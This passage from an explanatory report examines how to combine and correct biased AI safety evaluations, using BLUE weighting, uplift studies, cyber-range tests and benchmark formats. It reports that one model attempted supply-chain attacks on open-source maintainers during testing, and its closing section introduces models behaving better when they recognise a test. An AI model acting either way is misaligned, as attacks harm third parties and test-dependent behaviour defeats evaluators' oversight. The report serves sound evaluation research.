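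Mixing abilities can also create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall refusal ability and found 13 prompts on which the two groups differed. When they matched models separately within each type of request, only one of those prompts still showed a difference. The differences that disappeared may have come from combining unlike prompts. But the narrower ability estimates use the same prompts being tested, so matching on them could also have removed real differences between the developers.

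### What small families of models leave open

Educational tests often have thousands of test takers, while these two studies had 134 and 81 models in their main analyses. Many of the models also share a developer. Of the 192 models in Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 32 of the 81 in Stewart and colleagues' study were from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so a few developers' practices can produce a correlation that doesn't hold for another developer's model.

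Small samples make estimates for individual prompts unstable too. Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised this to 68%.

The number of abilities is also uncertain. Rivera and colleagues consider it well established that there are at least two, but some of their criteria favour two and others three. On HarmBench, seven abilities, one for each area of harm, predicted the hidden responses about as well (log-loss 0.255) as three did (0.258). Both studies reject a single ability, which is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to pool benchmarks just because they are all labelled "safety".

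Neither study provides the covariances that BLUE needs. The studies' correlations describe how scores vary together across models, but BLUE's matrix *V* describes how errors vary together when testers measure one model repeatedly.

### A hard case: help with dangerous biology

Developers have several kinds of evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Knowledge benchmarks measure the share of questions that the model answers correctly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites one on virology troubleshooting in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The study itself measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Access to language models raised their accuracy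 from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

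These two studies can both be expressed as odds ratios and still measure different quantities. The laboratory counts give an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0. Applying BLUE to the logarithms of the two odds ratios would give the computer study 89% of the weight and the laboratory trial 11%. The combined odds ratio would be about 3.45, with an interval of 2.2 to 5.4. This figure measures neither how much models help novices answer questions nor how much they help novices do laboratory work. The laboratory trial bears more directly on the danger, but it gets little weight because only nine people completed the tasks.

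The two results differ by 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, so a consistency check would raise some suspicion. With a slightly smaller trial, the check could easily have missed the problem. Because the size of the gap can't settle whether the studies have the same target, answering that question requires looking at what they measured.

The trial is also only weak evidence that models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. After seeing the low completion rates, they added an analysis of all the tasks together and estimated that success on a typical task with models was 1.4 times the internet-only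 rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Several steps separate a model's knowledge from what a novice can do with it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, while novices with access to models averaged 0.422. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice may not recognise as wrong. Physical technique also mattered, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

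To learn how to convert a benchmark score into laboratory uplift, an analyst would need measurements of both for several models of different strength. One trial with one generation of models provides only one data point, and many conversion rules would fit it.

### BLUE for several quantities

When instruments measure different quantities, the analyst can estimate the quantities separately but in one calculation. Put the readings in a column *y*, and let *H* be a table with a row for each instrument and a column for each quantity. The entries of *H* state how much each reading changes when each quantity changes by one unit. The best linear unbiased estimates are then

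x = (H′V⁻¹H)⁻¹H′V⁻¹y,

and their covariance matrix is (H′V⁻¹H)⁻¹. If there is only one quantity, *H* is the column of ones from the simpler formula, and the two results agree.

*Combining correlated measurements of several different physical quantities* (Valassi, 2003) derives the version in which each instrument measures exactly one quantity, so each row of *H* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The estimate of a quantity is unbiased only if the weights on its own readings sum to 1 and the weights on the readings of each other quantity sum to 0.

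In the running example, suppose the benchmark and the probe measure the harmful share in ordinary use, and the red team measures the harmful share under deliberate attack. If the errors are independent, the estimate for ordinary use is the 4.4% already calculated from the benchmark and the probe, and the estimate under attack is the red team's own 8.0%. Combining all three instruments into one estimate would give a figure between these two.

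Estimating both quantities together makes a difference only if errors are correlated across quantities. Suppose the benchmark and the red team have an error correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they share prompts. The estimate for ordinary use doesn't change, but the estimate under attack rises to 8.8%. The benchmark's reading is lower than the probe's, which suggests that the benchmark's random error is negative. Since the red team's error tends to have the same sign, the formula adjusts the red team's reading upwards. The standard error falls only from 2.00 to 1.95.

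Estimating the quantities separately also leaves fewer ways to check whether the readings agree. Valassi shows that, with normal errors, the test of agreement has degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of quantities. The example has three readings and two quantities, which leaves one degree of freedom. The benchmark can be checked against the probe, but there is no other reading to check the red team's against. Nisius requires at least as many readings as quantities for the same calculation. If each quantity has exactly one instrument, the formula returns the original readings.

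The larger drawback is that the analyst must know *H*. Suppose, ignoring the red team, that the probe monitors real traffic that mixes ordinary requests with attacks. If 10% of the traffic is attacks, the probe's 6.0% equals 0.9 times the ordinary rate plus 0.1 times the attack rate. The benchmark puts the ordinary rate at 4.0%, so the attack rate is (6.0 − 3.6) / 0.1, or 24%. If 20% of the traffic is attacks, the same readings give 14%. Assuming 10% when the true share is 20% would therefore raise the estimated attack rate by ten percentage points, and the reported standard error would not include this error.

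For a release limit stated as a percentage, the entries of *H* have to come from knowing how each test works and what traffic it covers. Factor analysis cannot supply them, although it estimates how strongly each benchmark responds to each factor. Psychometricians use such estimates to calculate a test taker's position on each factor, and McDonald and Burr's *A Comparison of Four Methods of Constructing Factor Scores* shows that two of the four methods give scores that are unbiased for given values of the factors and do not mix one factor with another. But factor scores are positions relative to a group of test takers, not shares of harmful responses. The estimated strengths also depend on which models were in the group, and in an exploratory analysis the researcher can change them by rotating the factors without changing the fit.

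### When a composite score is enough

Many decisions don't require an unbiased estimate of a rate. A developer with fifty versions of a model may only want to know which five deserve expensive testing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ranked models by a single score per benchmark, choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier answers. Their rankings closely matched those from the full benchmarks, with a rank correlation above 0.90, and used at least 80% fewer prompts on every benchmark where that accuracy was attainable and 99.9% fewer on the best one. Stewart and colleagues also accept that a composite can be good enough for ranking overall safety.

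Ranking models within one benchmark is easier to defend than ranking them across several. Spagliardi and colleagues consider validating one safety benchmark against another ill-posed, because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm. A simple average across them can also reward bad behaviour. For example, one could average the share of harmful requests a model refuses on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench with the share of harmless requests it answers on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses every request scores 100%, 100% and 0%, an average of 67%. A model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests on each of the first two and answers 60% of the harmless ones on the third also averages 67%, but only the second model is useful.

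Rivera and colleagues measured how this cancellation affects rankings. They used 25 selected prompts to try to reproduce the ranking by average score on these three benchmarks, and reached a rank correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three measured strictness in the same direction, the correlation rose to 0.96. The new average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a high score is not necessarily good, because refusing harmless requests now raises the score.

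A composite can still be a legitimate target if someone decides beforehand how much each part matters. A developer might count a harmful answer as three times as bad as a needless refusal and give the two rates weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Using BLUE weights here would make needless refusals count for more whenever the tester added prompts to the benchmark that measures them, because BLUE weights depend on precision rather than harm.

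Valassi proves that the best linear unbiased estimate of any such composite is the same weighted sum of the best estimates of its parts. A developer therefore loses no precision by publishing the separate estimates and their covariance matrix. A regulator who thinks a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a needless refusal can recalculate the composite from the same figures.

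## What a biased reading does to the combined estimate

Suppose the benchmark, the red team and the probe all estimate the same quantity, the share of requests that the model answers harmfully in real use, and that the true share is 8%. On average, the benchmark gives 4%, the red team 8% and the probe 6%, so their biases are −4, 0 and −2 percentage points. The readings in the running example equal these averages, and the standard errors are the same as before.

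The bias of a weighted average is the weighted sum of the biases, written *w*′*b*. With BLUE's weights of 76%, 5% and 19%, it is

0.762 × (−4) + 0.048 × 0 + 0.190 × (−2) = −3.43 percentage points.

The stated standard error is still 0.44 points, because its formula contains only variances and covariances. The bias is nearly eight times as large, so the 95% interval would contain the true 8% about twice in a billion repetitions of the whole exercise.

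BLUE's root mean squared error, which includes the bias, is √(3.43² + 0.44²), or 3.46 points. The tester would have done better to use the red team alone, which has an error of 2.0 points despite being the least precise of the three instruments, or the plain average of the three readings, which has an error of 2.1. Under the rule that allows release below 5%, BLUE's estimate of 4.57% would allow the release of a model that answers 8% of these requests harmfully.

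### Where a bias counts most

If every instrument has the same bias *c*, the combined estimate also has bias *c*, because the weights sum to 1. Choosing different weights that also sum to 1, or adding more instruments with the same bias, would not reduce it.

When the instruments have different biases, each bias shifts the combined estimate in proportion to that instrument's weight, and BLUE gives the most weight to the instrument with the smallest stated error. One point of bias shifts the combined estimate by 0.76 points if it is in the benchmark, 0.19 points if it is in the probe, and 0.05 points if it is in the red team.

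More data from the biased benchmark makes the combined estimate worse. If the tester ran 6,000 benchmark prompts instead of 1,500, the benchmark's standard error would fall to 0.25 points and its weight would rise to 93%. The combined bias would grow from −3.43 to −3.83 points, while the stated standard error would shrink to 0.24.

Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, analyse the case of one unbiased estimate and one that may be biased, such as a small randomised trial and a large observational study. If the errors are independent and the biased estimate has bias μ, the weight on it that minimises the mean squared error is

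σ_u² / (μ² + σ_u² + σ_b²),

where σ_u and σ_b are the standard errors of the unbiased and the biased estimate. The squared bias acts like extra variance. For the red team and the benchmark, the formula gives the benchmark a weight of 4 / (16 + 4 + 0.25), or 20%, whereas variances alone would give it 94%. The root mean squared error is then 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the red team alone and 3.8 for the variance weights. Even with the right weight, the biased benchmark adds little.

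A small bias adds less error than pooling removes. For two independent readings, variance weights give a more accurate estimate than the unbiased reading alone only when the bias is smaller than the standard error of the gap between the readings. For the benchmark and the red team, that limit is 2.06 points. A test at the usual 5% level would detect a bias of that size only about 17% of the time.

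Oberst and colleagues simulated several rules that estimate the bias from the gap between the readings and adjust the combination. These rules helped when the bias was close to zero. In one setting with two equally precise readings, most of them did the most harm at biases of about three to five standard errors, which are large enough to matter but still hard to tell from noise. At very large biases, most of the rules gave the biased reading little or no weight. No such rule can be more accurate than the unbiased reading alone at every size of bias. The rules also require the analyst to know which reading is unbiased, and a tester with a benchmark, a red team and a probe usually doesn't know that.

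### Why the readings cannot reveal their own biases

The three readings in the running example fit many combinations of true rate and biases equally well.

| True rate (%) | Benchmark bias (points) | Red-team bias (points) | Probe bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| 6 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 8 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 12 | −8 | −4 | −6 |

In general, *n* instruments give *n* equations in *n* + 1 unknowns, the target quantity and one bias for each instrument. Repeating the measurements makes each instrument's average more precise but doesn't add an equation. The readings determine only the differences between the biases. In every row of the table, for example, the benchmark's bias is four points below the red team's.

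The consistency test has the same limitation. The sum of scaled squared differences in the running example was 6.29, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 on a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding 3 points to every reading raises the combined estimate by 3 points too, so the differences, the sum and the p-value stay the same.

Engineers who measure line widths on computer chips have the same problem when they combine results from different kinds of microscopes and X-ray methods. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Titanic overconfidence* that adding the same constant to every correction in a consistent set produces another consistent set, and that nobody can observe an error that all the results share.

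The test can also miss biases that differ. With biases of −4, 0 and −2 points, it would give a p-value below 0.05 in only about 60% of repetitions. Dixson and colleagues examined three measurements of one line width, with 95% intervals: 12.9 ± 0.3, 13.4 ± 0.2 and 12.6 ± 0.3 nanometres. The test detected the disagreement, with a p-value below 0.01. When they added a variance of 0.25² to each result, the test no longer detected it, although they estimated the unexplained variation at 0.5 nanometres, twice the 0.25 they had allowed for. They therefore advise analysts with only a few results to assume that the results are inconsistent unless there is evidence that they agree.

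When the test does detect a disagreement, it doesn't identify the biased reading. In the running example, the red team's reading is the only unbiased one, but it contributes 2.94 of the 6.29, more than either of the others. An analyst who discards it as an outlier is left with two biased readings that pass the test, with a p-value of about 0.07, and give a combined estimate of 4.4%.

The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) warns that outlying readings are sometimes wrong, but that it is also "not infrequent" for the main body of data to be wrong. The review cites an earlier study in which B. N. Taylor concluded that which data are included matters more than how they are averaged.

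### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Testers can rarely check a combined estimate against the truth, but an official count made this possible for US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of adults who had received a first dose.

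| Survey | Typical number of responses | Source of respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet access | 4.2 |

Both large surveys overestimated uptake. The Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every wave. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the published chart.

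Nobody combined these surveys by BLUE. If someone had, allowing for the variance that each survey's own weighting adds, BLUE would have given the Facebook survey about 91% of the weight, the Household Pulse about 9%, and Axios-Ipsos less than half a percent. The combined estimate would have been nearly 17 points too high. The two large surveys were also closer to each other than to the truth, so Axios-Ipsos, the most accurate of the three, would have looked like the outlier.

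Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with an exact formula. The error of a survey's average is the product of three factors,

ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ,

where *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. The factor ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the survey includes that person. With 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults, the middle factor is about 32. When roughly half the population is vaccinated, σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only 0.01 is then enough to produce an error of about 16 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been.

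Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compares the Facebook survey in India with a telephone survey there. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and a median error of 39 points. The telephone survey had 2,700 responses and a median error of 16 points, which is still many times what random sampling would explain. Official counts can also be wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming the American count was off by 5% or 10%. They note that this may not cover every flaw in the reporting system.

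In their reply, *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), the Facebook survey's operators accept that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that they designed it to detect trends and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking. Yang and colleagues found that the American survey typically measured the weekly change in the vaccination rate as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000 people would, but measured the rate itself only as accurately as a random sample of 15.

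The assumption that the bias is steady can fail, however. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, as Bradley and colleagues point out.

A benchmark that reads four points too low could still show whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one, as long as the new training hasn't changed the bias. But it could not show whether either version meets a 5% limit.

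### A biased input that helps at first

Including the biased readings in the vaccine surveys would have been a mistake from the start. A simulation in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* shows how the same biased input can help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. Olivier Jeunen used BLUE to combine four estimates of how much reward a new decision rule would earn, all calculated from data collected under an old rule. Three were unbiased, or nearly so in large samples. The fourth, the direct method, averaged the predictions of a reward model that Jeunen gave a bias of 0.0025. He ran the simulation with 256 random seeds.

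Each estimate was scored by the probability density that it and its standard error assigned to the true value, which penalises estimates that are far from the true value but have small standard errors. With small samples, the bias was negligible next to the random errors, and the direct method often gave the best single estimate. BLUE matched or beat the individual estimates in most settings. At roughly a million samples, bias made up most of the direct method's error. Because the method's stated variance kept shrinking, BLUE kept giving it a large weight and scored worse as a result.

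Jeunen then tested BLUE on recommendation data from the online shop ZOZOTOWN. This time he left out the direct method, whose bias was apparent, and combined the other three types of estimate. The resulting interval was centred near the true value and 47% as wide as the most precise input's interval. He could check this because the dataset also included results collected under the new rule. Safety testers rarely have comparable data when deciding which instrument to leave out.

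### Treating bias as extra variance

A standard adjustment keeps all the instruments but reduces the weight of those that may be badly biased. It treats each instrument's bias as a random draw from a distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation *t* that the analyst chooses. If the bias is independent of the random error, whose standard error is *s*, the total error has variance *s*² + *t*². The analyst then uses these larger variances in the usual formula, so each weight is proportional to 1/(*s*² + *t*²).

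In the running example, suppose the analyst chooses spreads of 4 points for the benchmark, 0 for the red team and 2 for the probe.

| Instrument | Reading (%) | s² | t² | s² + t² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.0 | 0.25 | 16 | 16.25 | 12% |
| Red team | 8.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 49% |
| Probe | 6.0 | 1.00 | 4 | 5.00 | 39% |

The combined estimate is 6.74%, with a standard error of 1.40 points. The 95% interval is 4.0% to 9.5%, which contains the true 8%. The model would now fail the 5% rule on the estimate alone, although the interval still includes rates below 5%. If the biases are −4, 0 and −2, this estimate is 1.26 points too low on average. But its root mean squared error is 1.65 points, less than half that of the original BLUE and lower than the red team's 2.0.

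The example makes the method look better than it should, because the chosen spreads equal the actual sizes of the biases. If an analyst chose a spread of 1 point for every instrument, the combined estimate would be 5.2% with a standard error of 0.82 points, and the interval from 3.6% to 6.8% would not contain the true rate.

In medicine, analysts have obtained such spreads by asking experts. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalysed eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, only one of which was a randomised trial. They first defined the question of interest and wrote a short protocol for an ideal version of each study. They treated differences between a study and its ideal version as sources of internal bias, and differences between the ideal version and the question as sources of external bias. In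 a benchmark, a judge's mistakes would cause internal bias, and prompts unlike those in real use would cause external bias.

Assessors then gave a mean and a spread for each bias. The analysis subtracted the means from the results and added the squared spreads to the variances. The variance of the combined estimate almost tripled, and the estimated effect moved about 10% further from zero. Stating the judgments explicitly lets others challenge them, but they may still be wrong.

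Other adjustments are meant to avoid such judgments by estimating the extra error from how much the readings disagree. For example, the Particle Data Group (PDG) multiplies the standard error by √(χ² / (n − 1)), where χ² is the sum from the consistency test. In the running example, this factor is 1.77, which raises the standard error from 0.44 to 0.77 points and leaves the estimate at 4.57%.

A random-effects model instead adds the same extra variance to every reading. A standard estimate of that variance gives a spread of 1.46 points, a combined estimate of 5.4% and a standard error of 1.05 points. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that physicists and chemists generally favour the scaling method, while medical researchers favour random effects. It also reports that random effects performed better in numerical tests when the analyst had chosen the wrong model.

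| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE with the stated errors | 4.57 | 0.44 | 3.7 to 5.4 |
| Scaled errors | 4.57 | 0.77 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Random effects | 5.43 | 1.05 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Chosen spreads of 4, 0 and 2 | 6.74 | 1.40 | 4.0 to 9.5 |

Only the last interval contains the true 8%. The scaled and random-effects intervals are wider than BLUE's, but the extra width reflects only the disagreement between the readings. If all three instruments had been four points too low, the readings would have agreed apart from random error, and these two methods would typically have added little or nothing to the width of BLUE's interval.

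Random effects also make the weights more equal. The red team's weight rises from 5% to 18%, which helps here because the red team is unbiased. In medical research, small studies are sometimes the more biased ones, and giving them more weight then makes the estimate worse. *Quantifying, displaying and accounting for heterogeneity in the meta-analysis of RCTs* describes a compromise by Henmi and Copas, who keep the estimate from the original weights but take the interval from the random-effects model.

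With few readings, the estimate of the extra error is very uncertain. Dixson and colleagues estimated it at 0.5 nanometres, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3. They still prefer a random-effects model to one that ignores the disagreement, which gave an uncertainty up to five times smaller.

### When the biases lean one way

An analyst who uses weights of 1/(*s*² + *t*²) assumes that the instruments' biases are independent draws from distributions centred on zero, which is a weaker assumption than that every instrument is right on average. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, state the corresponding condition for random effects, which is that a study's characteristics must not predict the direction in which its true value differs from the overall mean. If positive and negative biases are equally likely, they tend to cancel as the analyst adds instruments.

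Biases in the same direction don't cancel, so each added instrument makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, even if the analyst chose the right size for the biases. Suppose that every instrument has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of −3 points, and that the analyst sensibly chooses a spread of 3 points for each bias. Each reading then has a total variance of 10. With three instruments, the combined standard error is 1.8 points, so the bias is 1.6 standard errors and the interval will often contain the truth. With ten instruments, the standard error is 1.0 and the bias is three standard errors. With forty, the bias is six standard errors.

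Estimates can be biased in the same direction even when separate teams use different methods. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared 34 German surveys of adults aged 18 to 59 with official vaccination figures. In 29 of them the error was too large to attribute to chance, and 24 of those 29 overestimated vaccination. The direction also changed over time, with seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimating vaccination and 23 of the 26 later ones overestimating it. An analyst who had learned the direction of the bias from the early surveys would have corrected most of the later ones the wrong way.

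Safety evaluations may also be biased in one direction, for example if testers fail to bring out behaviour that would appear in real use. An analyst who expects this should give the biases a nonzero mean, since Turner and colleagues' method allows for any mean. If the analyst expects the benchmark to read 3 points too low and the probe 1 point too low, each with a spread of 2 points, and still trusts the red team, the corrected readings are 7.0%, 7.0% and 8.0%. The combined estimate is 7.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

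Estimating the expected biases of −3 and −1 requires evidence beyond the three readings, such as a small trusted sample. An analyst who knows that an instrument reads too low, but not by how much, can use its reading only as a lower bound on the harmful share.

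## Why safety evaluations err, and in which direction

The biases of −3 and −1 points in that last correction were only illustrations. To find real ones, a tester needs to know what makes an instrument err, by how much, and in which direction. The direction often depends on whether the instrument measures a capability or a propensity.

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to succeed. A propensity is how often it does something under stated conditions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports evidence about both for one OpenAI model. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for exploiting software flaws, is evidence about capability, while the attacks it attempted on open-source software maintainers during testing are evidence about propensity.

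The choice of whether to include persistent jailbreaking in a test can bias estimates of capability and of ordinary behavior in opposite directions. Jailbreaking brings measured capability closer to the model's full ability, so a test without it underestimates capability. But few people attempt jailbreaks in ordinary use, so a test that includes them overestimates the harmful share there. The running example aims to estimate that share, so harder testing won't necessarily make its readings more accurate.

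### Too little elicitation

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can or will do. If testers put less into elicitation than a determined user would, they underestimate the model's capability. Overestimates need a specific cause, such as leaked answers or accidental help, because a model that completes a task under fair conditions has shown that it can do it.

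Time limits alone can have a large effect on evaluation results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether models can break into a well-secured system without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, it would have recorded at most six successes in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and at most five in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, so the same models' measured success rates would have fallen by at least half.

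Scores also fall when a model lacks tools or has a weak scaffold (the software around it that lets it plan and act). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how such losses combine on a coding benchmark where one of the best configurations scored 80.8%. From public comparisons, it estimates that a model keeps 90% of its score without extended reasoning, 69% without good tools and 53% with a weaker scaffold. Each comparison also switches to an older model, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of configuration alone. Multiplying them together with the figures for several other losses leaves about 12% of the best configuration's capability.

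That multiplication assumes the losses are independent, though Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that one element can compensate for another. Even so, small losses can compound into a large one. Nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's capability preserve only 63% together. They also cite work by the evaluator METR on certain agentic tasks, where differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did.

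*Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. For 12,668 of them, Gringras and Salahshoor could compare the tested models with the most capable one publicly available at the time of testing. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

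The size of the gap is less certain than the large sample suggests, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text state when the testing took place, and most dates are therefore estimates. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also tend to use newer models, so this smaller figure may not hold for the other papers.

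An accurate score for an old model is an unbiased estimate for that model. The error comes from using it as an estimate for a newer one. About half of the abstracts encourage this error by stating their conclusions about "AI" in general. Under-elicitation biases the estimate for the tested model itself, and readers often can't tell whether it occurred. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on or off.

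### A cyber test that errs the other way

AISI took more care over elicitation than most of those papers, and its result errs in the opposite direction. Zero Energy took five months to build and has no deliberately planted weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. But AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

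Whether each of these conditions counts as a bias depends on the target. The table considers two targets: the chance that someone using the public model could break into a defended company, and the chance that a model without safeguards could break into an unwatched network like this one.

| Test condition | Public model, defended company | No safeguards, unwatched network |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards disabled | Reading too high | No bias |
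| No security team | Reading too high | No bias |
| Head start from the setup error | Reading too high | Reading too high |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance where safeguards are active, so they can't be used as estimates of the first target. A government worried about stolen or jailbroken models would care more about the second, and for that target only the setup error is a defect.

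More runs would have reduced the random error but not removed this bias. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, so 12 out of 12 doesn't establish a rate near 100%. But the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, and an analyst who entered that zero into BLUE would give this reading all the weight.

The effect of the safeguards is hard to estimate from published figures. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but the share of break-ins the safeguards prevent could be lower or higher than that. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, and if each try independently has an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 59% of the time. But a break-in takes many steps, and a refusal at any of them could stop it. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to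 accounts it considers high-risk.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reaches a more reassuring conclusion, reporting that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's 11 successes in 11 completed runs don't necessarily contradict this, because the two evaluators tested the model on different systems, and a head start can matter most on a well-secured system.

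Benchmarks can also overstate capability, and the perfect score on ExploitBench may be an example. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, compares it with 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the original score is 61 points too high as an estimate of success against newly discovered flaws. Because that score is already the maximum, the original benchmark also couldn't measure any improvement in a later model.

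### Multiple choice, open questions and scaffolds

Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that the model takes on its own, but real users mostly ask open questions, and developers increasingly run models inside scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much these differences matter. Six leading models each answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras preregistered the design of this main study.

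In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the multi-agent scaffold, several copies of the model work together. Both scaffolds lowered the share of safe responses by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and has a final copy combine their answers. It lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions.

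The splitting step removed the answer options from most of the workers' questions. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained option markers before the split, but at most five did at any worker position afterwards. Most workers therefore answered an open question, and the final copy had to match their answers to options the workers had not been given.

This led Gringras to test the format on its own, with 4,400 further responses from five models. The models answered the same items with and without the options.

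| Items | Change in score without the options (points) |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | −1.0 (not significant) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −9.2 |

A tester who wants to measure behaviour in open conversation would therefore find more sycophancy and social bias with multiple-choice questions than with open ones. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, so the 19.6-point difference includes any errors by the judge as well as the effect of the format.

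The effect of removing the answer options also doesn't predict the effect of a scaffold that removes them. Open-ended questions raised the scores for sycophancy and social bias, but the map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score. A tester who adjusted only for the question format could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single composite score would distinguish safer models from less safe ones across these conditions. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show that composites are useless, but the study gives developers no good reason to base a release on one. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also helped build the testing software, so Gringras recommends an independent replication with software built using a different model.

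### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured share of harmful behaviour will be too low. The size of this bias depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes.

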